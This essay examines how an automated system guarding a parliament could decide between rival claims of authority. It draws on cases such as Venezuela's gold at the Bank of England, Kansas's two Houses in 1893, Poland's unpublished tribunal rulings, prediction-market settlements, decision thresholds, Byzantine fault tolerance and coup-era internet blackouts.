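The judge wrote to the Foreign Secretary to ask whom the British government recognised as Venezuela's head of state and head of government. A Foreign Office official replied by quoting a statement from February 2019 that recognised Guaidó as "constitutional interim President". According to *Maduro government wins UK appeal over Venezuelan gold*, the Court of Appeal found this ambiguous in 2020 because Britain still had diplomatic relations with Maduro's government. Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London.

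The Supreme Court disagreed in December 2021. It held that British courts must accept the government's statement about whom it recognises, whatever its diplomats do, and cannot examine whether Guaidó's appointments were lawful in Venezuela. Linklaters' *Supreme Court upholds in part the appeal of the Guaidó Board* explains that this left Maduro's board with one argument, that British courts should recognise the Tribunal's judgments against those appointments.

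The High Court ruled against Maduro's board in July 2022, as reported in JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022). In June 2023 the Court of Appeal held that recognising the Tribunal's judgments would contradict the government, and that British courts and ministers must speak with one voice on such matters. By then the government no longer recognised Guaidó either, according to Latham & Watkins' *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine*.

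The British courts relied on a statement from the foreign ministry, so ministers decide between rival bodies abroad. Their reasons need not be purely legal. A minister defended the recognition of Guaidó by saying that he had followed Venezuela's constitution, but also that 3.6 million people had fled the country and the government was repressing dissent. This arrangement is reasonable for a foreign dispute, because British ministers are not claimants. If the machine in the parliament building followed the same rule, the government whose order is in dispute would decide which parliament is real.

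The Bank's wait did little harm to the gold, which was worth about $4 billion by 2026. US forces captured Maduro that January, but the Bank still has the gold. In September it said it could not act until a court ruled on who had authority over the account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*. Patrol robots ordered to clear a building could not wait years for a ruling, as the Bank can.

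### One official's certificate

American law avoids most of this litigation by letting one official decide. The Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits* gives the text of the relevant provision of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1941. It applies when a Federal Reserve bank holds property for a foreign state that the United States recognises, or for that state's central bank. The procedure has two steps:

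1. The foreign state's representative certifies to the Secretary of State who has authority over the property. The Secretary must already recognise this representative as accredited.
2. The Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank.

If the bank then pays out on that person's order, the payment is "conclusively presumed to be lawful" and nobody can hold the bank liable for it. The law covers insured commercial banks in the same way.

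In January 2019 Secretary of State Michael Pompeo certified that Guaidó had authority over Venezuelan government accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other insured banks, as reported in Bloomberg's *U.S. Asserts Guaido's Control Over Key Venezuela Bank Accounts*. Pompeo did not have to show that Guaidó controlled anything in Venezuela.

A machine could apply such a rule in seconds, using one public key for the certifying office. But it would count one decision twice if it treated the representative's certificate and the Secretary of State's as separate confirmations, because the Secretary also chooses which representative to recognise. The Secretary gained more power over Venezuelan money in 2026, when the White House's *Executive Order No. 14373. Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* directed that certain funds stay in US Treasury accounts for purposes the Secretary determines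 on Venezuela's behalf.

A legislature could similarly name an office to certify which of two rival parliaments is genuine. That office would have to be hard for the government or a faction in parliament to take over.

### Two Houses in one hall

In January 1893, two rival Houses of Representatives met in the same hall in Kansas. The Republicans and the Populists, a farmers' party, each claimed a majority after a disputed election and elected their own speaker. For weeks both Houses held daily sessions and ignored each other's acts. A machine that favoured whichever body met in the official chamber, as Parra's argument implies it should, could not have chosen between them.

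In mid-February the Populists locked the Republicans out. George Douglass, the Republican speaker, led his members back in with the help of a sledgehammer, according to the Kansas Historical Society. The Republicans then recruited 600 guards and refused the governor's order to leave. On the night of February 16 the Populists agreed to wait for the state supreme court while the Republicans held the hall, according to the Kansas Oral History Project's *1893 Protest Photos*.

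The question reached the court after L. C. Gunn, a businessman, refused to appear as a witness before a committee of the Republican House. The House's sergeant-at-arms arrested him on a warrant that Douglass had signed as speaker. Gunn argued that Douglass's House was not the House of Representatives, so its officer had no authority to arrest him. He did not claim that the signature on the warrant was forged.

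The Kansas Supreme Court denied Gunn's petition (*In re Gunn*). It relied mainly on the election certificates that officials had issued before the session began. Republicans held certificates for a majority of the 125 seats, so the court treated their House as the lawful one. The governor and the state Senate had dealt with the Populist House instead, but the court did not consider itself bound by their choice. It also refused to consider most evidence of what happened after the two Houses organised, so the weeks of rival votes and the sledgehammer incident carried little weight.

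The Populists objected that some Republicans had won their certificates through fraud or error. A legislature normally judges disputes over its own members' elections, but somebody has to decide who may vote on those disputes. Under the court's approach, the people with certificates may vote. This gives power to the officials who issue certificates and to the judges who decide that certificates count. The Kansas Supreme Court's judges disagreed about how far they could inquire, as the court recalled in an 1897 decision (*58 Kan. 368*).

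This is the most useful of the three methods for a machine, because designers can load the certified list of members before any crisis and neither side can add names to it afterwards. In Caracas, both speakers drew their votes from the Assembly elected in 2015, so a machine could have compared Guaidó's roll call with the list of members and alternates to check whether he had a quorum, but Parra could not supply any names to compare.

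The method fails when the dispute is about the election itself. Venezuela held another legislative election in December 2020, which the opposition boycotted and Britain called illegitimate. After that, two rival assemblies each had a certified list of members, and the newer list was not necessarily the more legitimate one.

### When the court is in dispute

In Kansas, both Houses were willing to wait for a single supreme court, but Poland's Constitutional Tribunal no longer has that standing. Its rulings appear in the official gazette, the Journal of Laws, which the prime minister's office publishes. In March 2016, the Law and Justice (PiS) government refused to publish a judgment against its changes to the tribunal. The government of Donald Tusk, an opponent of PiS, has since done the same to a tribunal full of PiS-era appointees, according to I-CONnect's *A new step in the Polish constitutional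 crisis*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Poland* (2026) reports that it has withheld more than 40 rulings.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in September 2025 that its judgments are in force even if the prime minister does not publish them. *Polish constitutional court rules against government's practice of not publishing its rulings* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reported that the government was certain to ignore this ruling because it considers some of the judges illegitimate. The presiding judge, Jarosław Wyrembak, held one of the disputed seats, so a panel whose own membership was contested decided whether the tribunal's rulings count.

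Polish officials have had to choose between obeying the constitutional tribunal and following a parliamentary resolution. A tribunal ruling of June 2024 could raise the pensions of 150,000 to 200,000 people, but the state pensions agency says it takes effect only on publication, according to Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights. The Venice Commission, an advisory body on constitutional law, has reservations about the tribunal's composition but still thinks the government should publish its judgments. However, parliament warned public bodies in a March 2024 resolution that they may break the law by acting on improperly made rulings, Polskie Radio reports.

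In 2026 the dispute spread to the list of judges. President Karol Nawrocki, who is aligned with the opposition, refused to swear in four new judges. They took their oaths in parliament before a notary, but the tribunal's president turned them away. The European Court of Human Rights ordered the tribunal to accept them, and the tribunal replied that the European court had no authority over the matter, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026).

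A designer can't avoid this dispute by choosing a reputable source. A machine that reads only the Journal of Laws lets the prime minister block any ruling by not publishing it. If it reads the tribunal's website instead, it accepts judges whom the government and parliament reject. Even checking each judge's appointment would still require deciding whether a notary's ceremony counts as an oath.

Libya has two rival constitutional courts. In June 2022 a United Nations mission praised the country's judiciary for remaining largely unified despite years of political division. The House of Representatives, which sits in the east, then passed laws that created a new Supreme Constitutional Court in Benghazi. The new court began work in December 2025, according to *Fractured and Weakened* (2026) by the International Commission of Jurists (ICJ), a human rights organisation. Ahram Online's *A judicial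 bifurcation in Libya* reports that the older Supreme Court in Tripoli had already declared the move unconstitutional.

The Benghazi court has in turn ruled that Tripoli's constitutional chamber is abolished, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Political Division Deepens Rift Over Libya's Constitutional Court*. In February 2026 the UN's envoy, Hannah Tetteh, told the Security Council that the two courts were issuing conflicting rulings. South Africa's government ended a similar exchange by backing down, but rival political camps back the two Libyan courts. A deference rule such as "obey the constitutional court" would give a machine in Libya two contradictory instructions, each backed by a ruling.

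### How a betting market chose a president

Software has already had to act on a dispute between two claimants, though only to pay out bets. Polymarket, an online prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, relies on a service called UMA to establish the outcome. Someone proposes a result, and anyone can challenge it within two hours by posting a bond (Fortune, *Polymarket whale won 40 million betting on Trump*, 2024). According to NexusFi, a first challenge starts a new round of proposals, and a second sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's tokens. The software then pays out based on their vote.

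The US election of November 2024 was an easy case for the system because the Associated Press, Fox and NBC all declared Donald Trump the winner. The $3.6 billion market settled the same morning.

Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024 was a much harder case. The electoral council announced that Maduro had won but did not publish full results. The opposition put more than 24,000 voting receipts online and said they showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by 30 points. Polymarket's rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source, but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting.

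Traders at first gave Maduro a 95% chance of being declared the winner, according to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*. His price fell to 75% on August 2 and 57% on August 5. The next day the market, with $6.15 million in bets, settled in favour of González. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, a blog post about the market, argued that the market's wording was unclear but probably favoured Maduro. It preferred the rule on Manifold, a rival site, that the electoral council's announcement alone decided the result.

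Manifold's rule was clear because it gave the decision to an electoral council, but the council's honesty was in dispute. Polymarket's rule gave the decision to token holders, who have more votes the more tokens they own and may have bet on the result. They took nine days to decide. The receipts were good evidence that González had won more votes, but Maduro was sworn in the following January and governed for another year. "Who will win?" could mean who received more votes or whom officials would accept as president, and the answers differed.

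Tighter definitions shift such arguments to other questions. In January 2026 Polymarket refused to count Maduro's capture as an invasion of Venezuela, because its rules required an offensive intended to establish control over territory. The decision angered many traders, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as 'No'*.

### What a system can report

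A system that can't determine which body is the legislature can still report who recognises which body, and on what ground. For the two groups in the earlier example, from a parliament of 300, the report might look like this:

| Who | Recognises | Ground given | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior ministry | The group in the building | It met in the official chamber | Its own order is in dispute |
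| 160 people who signed by name | The group in the hotel | They are a majority of members | They are one of the two groups |
| Electoral commission | Neither | Confirms that 158 of the 160 hold certificates | Its list is two months old |
| Constitutional court | Neither so far | It has not heard the case | None known |
| Three foreign governments | The group in the hotel | A joint statement | They made one decision together |

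The system would mark both groups' resolutions as contested and attach the table. The commission's entry supports the group at the hotel, since 158 is more than the 151 needed for a majority, but it doesn't establish that members may meet there. More foreign governments would add little evidence if they all signed the same statement.

Each entry needs a date, because recognition changes, as Britain's recognition of Guaidó did. It should also include the scope of the recognition, because a ministry may deal with one group over the budget while refusing to accept its vote on the emergency decree. The system should record statements and conduct separately, since the British courts reached opposite conclusions about Guaidó depending on which they relied on.

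The contested status should apply only to acts on which the groups disagree. If both order the patrol robots to leave the building, the machine doesn't need to determine which is parliament. Venezuela's rivals are trying something similar with the gold. In October 2026, the government and representatives of the Assembly elected in 2015 formed a joint panel of six to recover it (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Forms Gold Panel of 6 for London*, 2026). They agreed on a work plan in November (De La Cruz, *Delegations for National Dialogue define roadmap to recover Venezuelan gold*, 2026). The Bank of England still needs a court order, but if both sides ask for the same one, the judge may not have to decide who governs Venezuela.

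## How much evidence is enough to act on?

Even when a resolution is marked as contested, the machine in the parliament building must either stop its patrol robots or let them continue. It can't wait for certainty, because someone can always raise another doubt, and in the meantime the robots are either clearing the building or not. Its designers have to decide how likely a report must be to be true before the machine acts on it, and that threshold depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

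### The threshold

The machine can make two mistakes. It can act on a false report, at a cost F, or ignore a true one, at a cost M. If p is the probability that the report is true, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and ignoring the report has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

Medical researchers use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. B corresponds to M, and H to F.

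Suppose the machine receives a report that parliament has voted the ministry's order void. Stopping for a false report would delay a lawful order by a few minutes, while ignoring a true one would remove a legislature from its own building. Someone who considers the second mistake four times as bad would set F = 1 and M = 4, which gives a threshold of 0.2. The machine should then stop if the probability that the report is true is above 0.2, even if the report is probably false.

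Now suppose the message is that parliament has ordered the robots to drive the ministry's soldiers out by force. Acting on a false message could kill people, which no later correction could undo. Ignoring a true one leaves the soldiers in place until somebody else deals with them. If F = 99 and M = 1, the threshold is 0.99.

A single report can easily leave the probability of a vote between these thresholds. Suppose a feed from the public broadcaster reports 90% of real votes and, when there has been no vote, falsely reports one 5% of the time. A report is then 18 times as likely if the vote took place, so it multiplies the odds of a vote by 18. With members in the chamber and an order to clear it, the designers might put the chance of a vote at 10% before any report arrives, or odds of 1 to 9. One report raises the odds to 18 to 9, a probability of 67%, which is easily enough for a stand-down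 but far too low for force. At these error rates, one report justifies a stand-down if the starting probability is above about 1.4%, but justifies force only if it is above about 85%.

The probability has to cover everything that gives the vote legal effect, and small doubts add up. If the designers are 95% sure that a resolution is authentic, 80% sure that an authentic one would be within parliament's powers and properly passed, and 98% sure that nobody has since suspended it, the combined probability is about 74%. Better signatures can't raise it above 78%, because most of the doubt is about parliament's powers and procedure.

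Sometimes the machine has time to check before it decides. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two probability thresholds for treating a patient. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and tests only in between. The same method applies if the machine can query a second channel. Suppose that channel has the same error rates as the first, and that the query and the delay together are a tenth as bad as a false stand-down. With F = 1 and M = 4, the query is worthwhile when the probability is between about 4% and 63%. At 67%, which is above that range, the machine should stop the robots at once and check afterwards.

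### The cost of waiting for certified copies

Designers who worry about forgery tend to think mostly about F, with good reason, since forged orders freed two murderers in Florida. But India's prisons show what happens when officials neglect M.

On July 8, 2021, India's Supreme Court granted interim bail to 13 prisoners in Agra, some of whom had been in prison for up to two decades. A juvenile justice board had found that they were minors when they committed their crimes. The prison held them for another four days. The Hindu reported that prisoners were waiting days for release because certified paper copies of their bail orders were slow to arrive, and its reporting prompted the court to take up the matter. Bar and Bench reported that at a hearing on July 16, Chief Justice N. V. Ramana complained that the courts were "still looking at the skies for pigeons" to deliver orders.

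That day, in *In Re* (2021), the Supreme Court of India proposed FASTER (Fast and Secured Transmission of Electronic Records), a system in which court staff would send digitally signed copies of orders directly to prisons and other bodies that had to carry them out. Some prisons could not receive them. Of the nineteen states that reported on their prisons' internet access, four had none or only partial coverage, according to The Leaflet's *SC directs states to implement FASTER system*. The rules were another obstacle, because a prison that accepted only paper could not act on an electronic copy even if its signature was valid. Calcutta High Court's *Standing Order* records that the Supreme Court also told the recipients to amend their procedures to recognise the electronic copies.

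FASTER began operating in March 2022 with 73 designated officers and 1,887 email addresses. The Leaflet's *CJI launches software to transmit court orders swiftly* reports that each order carries the digital signatures of an authorised court officer and of the institution. The court gave prisons a check that takes minutes, so they could guard against forged orders without holding people for days.

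A simple calculation shows how much needless detention the old practice could cause. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 bail orders that reach a prison are genuine, and waiting for the paper copy takes four days. Catching the one forgery then keeps the other prisoners in detention for a combined 3,996 extra days, or nearly 11 years. The case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger for a stay of execution, which The Hindu noted FASTER could also carry. Obeying a false stay delays the execution by a day, while ignoring a real one kills someone. With F = 1 and M = 999, the threshold is 0.001, so even a doubtful phone call is enough reason to stop.

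Faster delivery did not end the problem, because officials can still find fault with an order they have received. In the Supreme Court of India's *Aftab versus The State of Uttar Pradesh* (2025), a trial court had ordered a man's release on May 27, 2025. The order gave his name, his father's name, the case details and the sections of law, but cited "Section 5" of one statute without adding "sub-section (1)". The jailer applied for a correction the next day and kept him in jail until June 24. The Supreme Court called this "nitpicking" over a trivial matter, said the man had lost at least 28 days of liberty because of it, and ordered the state to pay him 500,000 rupees. The state had paid by June 27, according to The Week's *After SC rap over delay in release from jail* (2025).

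The missing sub-section that the jailer objected to was weak evidence of fraud, because clerks also leave sub-sections out of genuine orders. The court suspected that this objection might not have been his true reason and ordered an inquiry. A machine with a strict format check would also reject genuine orders over such omissions, with no bad motive involved.

Missing records may also be keeping people in prison. *Prisoners Granted Bail But Not Released* (Anamika MJ, 2026) reports that Kerala's prison database showed 341 inmates still in prison more than seven days after getting bail, and held the court's order for only 60 of them. In September 2026, Kerala's High Court told officials to find out whether courts had failed to upload the orders or the software had lost them. The figures don't show how many of the 341 were still in prison because of a missing order.

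### Combining several reports

The machine can reduce both kinds of mistake by checking several channels. Suppose the starting probability that a vote took place is only 1%, and each of three channels reports a vote 90% of the time when there was one and 5% of the time when there wasn't. If their errors are independent, all three will report a vote that took place with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, and one that didn't with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. Three matching reports would therefore raise the probability that the vote took place from 1% to about 98%.

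Over 10,000 such evenings, parliament would hold a vote on 100 of them, and all three channels would report it on about 73 of those. On the 9,900 evenings without a vote, all three would falsely report one about 1.2 times. Given three matching reports, the probability of a real vote is therefore about 98%. That is just below the threshold for force, and a fourth matching report would raise the probability above it.

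All three channels could also report a vote that never happened because of one shared failure. For example, they might all take their news from parliament's press office, and someone might have stolen its password. If the chance of such a failure is 2%, it produces 198 false alarms on the 9,900 evenings without a vote. All three channels then report a vote on about 272 evenings, and the vote is real on 73 of them, or 27%, down from 98%. That would still justify a stand-down at the 0.2 threshold.

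More channels do not help if the same failure affects them all:

| Channels, all reporting a vote | Probability of a real vote if errors are independent | With a 2% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 12% |
| 2 | 77% | 27% |
| 3 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 23% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 15% |

Two independent channels are far better evidence than ten that can fail together. The figures in the last column eventually fall because perfect agreement among many channels starts to suggest a shared failure. If each of ten channels misses one real vote in ten, all ten will report a real vote only about 35% of the time, while the shared failure always produces ten matching reports.

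Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). They took error rates from experiments in which witnesses picked out the culprit about half the time, and assumed that 1% of line-ups were so badly run that 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses could then raise the probability of guilt to 95%. With one bad line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues also cite an ancient Jewish rule that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if it unanimously condemned him to death.

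Their model is deliberately simple. It assumes that a bad line-up misleads every witness equally, and the 2% in the parliament example is invented. But a shared failure limits certainty whatever the details. Even if the three channels made no other mistakes, a 2% rate of shared failure would keep a 1% starting probability from rising above 34%. Reaching the 0.99 needed for force would require a shared failure rate below about one in 10,000, which nobody could establish by testing.

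Designers should therefore trace where each channel gets its information before they add another. An intruder like the one in Brazil could make a court's database, its website and the verification code on a printed order all confirm a false warrant, so the three should count as one source, as should five newspapers that reprint the same news agency report.

### Counting sources

The calculation so far relies on error rates that designers can only guess. Computer scientists who study networks of unreliable machines often use a different method, which needs only a limit, called f, on how many machines an attacker can corrupt. A corrupt machine may do anything, including send false messages, send nothing or coordinate with other corrupt machines.

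If at most f sources are corrupt, f + 1 matching reports must include at least one from an honest source. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) applies this reasoning to a service copied across several computers. A user accepts a result once f + 1 of the computers have sent the same signed reply.

The machine must also be able to get those f + 1 reports when all f corrupt sources stay silent, so it needs f + 1 honest sources, or 2f + 1 sources in total. Suppose parliament's machine receives reports from the constitutional court's registry, the electoral commission, the public broadcaster and two foreign universities that monitor a transparency log. If an attacker can corrupt any two of these, f is 2, and the machine should act on three matching reports. The two corrupt sources can't produce three reports by themselves or prevent the three honest ones from doing so.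 With only four sources, two silent ones could keep the machine from ever acting on a real vote.

The reports have to match on the text and the session number, because two sources that say only that "parliament has voted" may be talking about different votes. An honest source can be mistaken, as the Law Library of Congress was about when martial law ended in South Korea. The counting rule protects against lies from up to f sources, but the designers still have to choose sources that were in a position to know.

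Many descriptions of such systems give a larger number, 3f + 1, but it applies to a different task, in which several computers must agree on one sequence of events even though messages may arrive late. Castro and Liskov explain that the group must be able to proceed without hearing from f of its members, since those may be corrupt and silent. But the silent members may instead be honest and slow, in which case f of the members who answered are corrupt. The honest answers must still outnumber the corrupt ones. With four computers and one corrupt, the group can proceed on three answers, at least two of them honest. With three computers, it would have to proceed on two answers, which might contradict each other.

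*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that uses 3f + 1 computers to agree on the order of requests when up to f of them may be corrupt, but only 2g + 1 to carry out the requests when up to g of those may be corrupt. The parliament machine needs the larger number only if its designers split control of the robots among several computers. Those computers would have to agree on whether the ministry's order came before or after parliament's resolution. Otherwise, one might withdraw the robots while another sends them back in. The court registry and the broadcaster only have to report what they know, and don't need to agree with each other.

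Counting sources does not solve the problem of shared failure, because f is the number of sources that can go wrong together. Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently, and say that under attack this takes deliberate work, such as giving each computer different software, a different password and a different administrator. An interior ministry that can give orders to both the broadcaster and the electoral commission can corrupt both sources with one decision.

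Operators of internet clocks have long dealt with this problem. *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices* (Reilly, Stenn and Sibold, 2019) advises operators who need accurate time to use at least four independent and diverse sources. It warns that clocks from different manufacturers may contain the same chips or firmware, and that an attacker who controls the network could falsify the time from every server. Around the leap second of June 2015, many computers received one time from two of their four sources and a slightly different time from the other two. The sources disagreed only because two had added the extra second all at once and two had spread it over several hours. Sources that report on a parliament can split in the same way, for instance if two count martial law as over when the assembly votes to end it and two wait for the president to lift it. The designers therefore have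 to specify in advance which event they are asking about.

### Attackers, disputed costs and irreversible stand-downs

A channel's accuracy in quiet years is weak evidence of its accuracy on the night of a coup, because an attacker chooses when to lie. Someone who controls the broadcaster's feed can leave it accurate for a decade and falsify it once. If the chance of a false report that night is 50% for each of the three channels instead of 5%, three matching reports raise a 1% starting probability to less than 6%, even with no shared failure. This is a serious objection to any threshold based on past frequencies. Counting sources answers part of it, since that rule doesn't depend on how often the corrupt sources have lied before. But choosing f still requires a judgment about the attacker's reach. When the government's own order is in dispute, the safest assumption is that every source it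 can command is corrupt. If the remaining sources can't supply f + 1 reports, the designers need to find better sources before refining the formula.

People also disagree about F and M. The interior ministry would say that a false stand-down, with a mob outside, is far worse than a short delay in obeying parliament. Doctors face the same difficulty, even though they can measure many of the harms in trials. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that doctors have not widely used the threshold model because its thresholds differed so much from those they apply in practice. Their version adds a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease, so two patients with the same test results can rationally choose differently.

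The two sides don't have to agree on F and M themselves, because only the ratio of F to M affects the threshold. Even if they disagree about the ratio, strong evidence can satisfy both. Suppose parliament's lawyers set the threshold at 20% and the ministry's set it at 80%. If the starting probability is 10%, one report raises it to 67%, which is enough for parliament's lawyers but not for the ministry's. A second independent report raises it to 97%, which is enough for both. When the probability stays between the two thresholds, a legislature can fix the ratio by statute, which is at least more open than leaving a contractor to set it in the code.

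The hardest objection is that a stand-down can itself be irreversible. If the robots are holding a door against armed men, stopping for five minutes may get people killed. Designers therefore can't set the threshold just by whether an order is called a "stand-down", and have to estimate F for each task. The robots could stop removing members from the chamber but keep the outer doors locked, since parliament's resolution concerns only the order to clear the building.

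The threshold also depends on how long the action lasts. A ten-minute pause might do a harm of F = 1, while leaving the building unguarded until morning might do a harm of F = 20. If M is 4 in both cases, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.83. A single report at 67% then justifies the pause but not leaving the building unguarded until morning, and the machine can use the ten minutes to look for a second source.

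## What should a system do when communications are cut?

A second source doesn't help if the machine in the parliament building can't reach it. Suppose the machine's network connection fails at 11:05 p.m., five minutes after the interior ministry's order and three minutes before parliament's resolution would have arrived. The machine receives nothing, just as it would if parliament had never voted, so it can't tell whether there was no vote or somebody blocked the news of one.

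### When silence is evidence

Silence is evidence that no vote took place only if news of a real vote would probably have arrived. The broadcaster's feed in the earlier calculation reports 90% of real votes and falsely reports one 5% of the time when there was none. If the feed is working, the chance of hearing nothing is 10% when there was a vote and 95% when there wasn't. Silence then lowers the probability of a vote from 10% to about 1.2%. If someone has cut the feed, silence is certain either way and the probability stays at 10%.

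Often the machine won't know whether the feed is working:

| Chance that the feed is down | Probability of a vote after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

The table treats failures as independent of votes, but a government may cut the network because parliament is voting. Suppose the links go down on 50% of the evenings when parliament votes and on 10% of the others. When its links are down, the machine should then raise its estimate of the probability of a vote from 10% to about 36%, above the 20% threshold for a stand-down. But if plotters cut the network early enough to stop members from meeting, a blackout makes a vote less likely. The machine should therefore record when the links failed and whether parliament was already sitting.

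Silence is also stronger evidence when the silent party could have answered. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, applied this reasoning to Myanmar's army, which seized power in 2021. In *Myanmar* (2025), the IPU's governing council decided that the army's silence about specific allegations of torture and killing gave those allegations serious weight. Myanmar's diplomats had sent the IPU a note that February, so they had a way to reply.

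### Blackouts during seizures of power

In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Their total includes blocks on single services such as WhatsApp. They linked 125 of the shutdowns to armed conflict and 64 to protests.

Myanmar's newly elected parliament was due to convene on February 1, 2021, the day of the coup. Internet service began to fail at 3:30 that morning, according to OONI's *A multi-perspective view of Internet censorship in Myanmar*. Some providers lost much more service than others, which suggests that the army had no central switch. By midday, connectivity was back to 75% of its usual level (NetBlocks, 2021). The army soon got better at cutting service. A shutdown on February 6 lasted 28 hours, and from February 14 most providers went offline at 1 a.m. for 72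 nights, usually for eight hours. South Korea's National Assembly voted against martial law at about 1 a.m. Under a nightly shutdown like Myanmar's, a system that relied on the internet would not have received the result until about 9 a.m.

On September 21, 1993, President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament and had the telephone lines to its building cut. The Christian Science Monitor's *Six Defiant Days in the Life Of Russia's `Red Republic'* describes how deputies met anyway and registered at tables in the lobby. The Constitutional Court ruled the next day that Yeltsin had violated the constitution, according to The Moscow Times' *Crisis Chronology*.

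The deputies' own vote was harder to assess. The full Congress of People's Deputies needed two-thirds of its 1,031 members, or 688, for a quorum, and too few came. Parliament then expelled about 90 deputies who worked for the executive, and the Congress voted to impeach Yeltsin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Game of ‘Chicken’ Has Russian Parliament Nervous* (1993). The expulsions lowered the quorum to 638. A machine that had lost contact on September 21 would still have had the old membership list, so even with an exact attendance count, it could have wrongly concluded that the session lacked a quorum under parliament's own rules.

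The power went off on September 24, and on October 4 the army shelled the building and arrested parliament's leaders. Yeltsin's government later moved in, and one weekend the prime minister's staff could not call out, though people could still call in. An anonymous note alleging a coup plot was circulating in parliament, but a government spokesman blamed a burst hot-water pipe, according to The Moscow Times' *Phone Lines Cut by Pipe, Not Plotters*. An automated system waiting for a call from the building would have received none, but it might have got an answer by calling the building itself.

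### Votes held online

On February 4, 2021, about 70 of Myanmar's elected members took their oaths in the capital. The next day 300 met online and set up a committee to act for parliament. The IPU's 2021 decision, *Myanmar*, attributes its account of the oath-taking to the complainant, while its 2025 decision repeats the account without attribution. A machine that treated the two decisions as independent confirmations would have counted one account twice. Dawn's *Defying junta, Myanmar lawmakers convene for oath of office* (2021) puts the number at about a dozen. Frontier Myanmar's *NLD lawmakers in Nay Pyi Taw defy military, take oath of office* agrees with the higher figure and includes a photograph of a member holding his signed oath.

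Three hundred was a clear majority of the 476 members elected in November 2020. But the constitution also let the army appoint 166 members, and 300 is less than half of the combined 642.

The committee numbered and dated its announcements, as references in a briefing by Progressive Voice (2021) show. This takes little effort and is useful because someone who receives numbers 5 and 7 knows that number 6 is missing, although they can't tell whether a number 8 was issued.

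Members of Tunisia's parliament met online on March 30, 2022, eight months after President Kais Saied suspended it. Zoom and Microsoft Teams stopped connecting at about 1:30 that afternoon, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder. The members switched to a third service, GoToMeeting, IFEX reported. The deputy speaker said 124 of 217 members attended and 116 voted to repeal Saied's emergency measures, according to Shafaq News' *Tunisia's suspended parliament defies president in vote against his measures* (2022). Saied dissolved parliament the same day. Prosecutors opened investigations against at least 20 of the members, according to Amnesty International's *Tunisia* (2022).

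Even the cause of the outage was disputed. The communications minister denied disabling the services, a member of parliament blamed the authorities, and a joint statement in Access Now's *Tunisia* (2022) called for an investigation.

Outsiders still had fairly good evidence of the vote that evening. Attendance figures ranged from about 120 to 124, all above 109, the smallest majority of 217. The count of 116 votes was also above 109, although that number came from the deputy speaker. This evidence could not settle whether a suspended parliament could hold a valid sitting. The International Commission of Jurists' *Tunisia* (2022) argues that the constitution barred Saied from dissolving parliament during a state of exception. That undermines his response to the vote but doesn't establish that the vote followed the required procedure.

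### Getting a message through

If parliament digitally signs its resolution, a member can carry it to the machine on a memory stick or as a printed barcode, and the machine can check the signature offline with its stored keys. But soldiers may search the member. While offline, the machine also can't check whether a key has been stolen or a court has since stayed the resolution. It needs a port or scanner that people in the building can reach, which intruders could use to attack it.

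Radio and text messages can carry a notice without a courier. When Myanmar's government ordered mobile data off on February 6, 2021, it left voice calls and texts working, according to Telenor's *Data network restored in Myanmar* (2021). One text message holds 140 bytes, enough for a resolution's number, its hash and a 64-byte Ed25519 signature. With a post-quantum signature, which is much larger, the notice would need at least 18 messages. The army could still have jammed a radio signal or ordered the phone companies to block the texts.

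Parliament could also send a signed notice every ten minutes while it is sitting, stating the current time and the number of its latest resolution. If the 11:10 notice arrives and the number hasn't changed, the machine has positive evidence that there has been no new vote. If the notices stop, it can detect that something is wrong.

One missing notice shouldn't raise an alarm. If 1% of notices get lost at random, a machine that expects one every ten minutes will miss at least one on about three days in four. Three in a row would go missing only about once in 19 years, but waiting for three takes half an hour. Real faults last longer than random losses, as the burst pipe did.

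The mobile operator Telenor did something similar in Myanmar. It published the government's orders to the company until February 14, 2021, when it announced that it could no longer update the list, later citing the safety of its employees. Readers learned that something had changed but not what the new orders were. A clerk guarded by a soldier, however, might be unable to stop the notices, and would then have to keep certifying that parliament had passed nothing.

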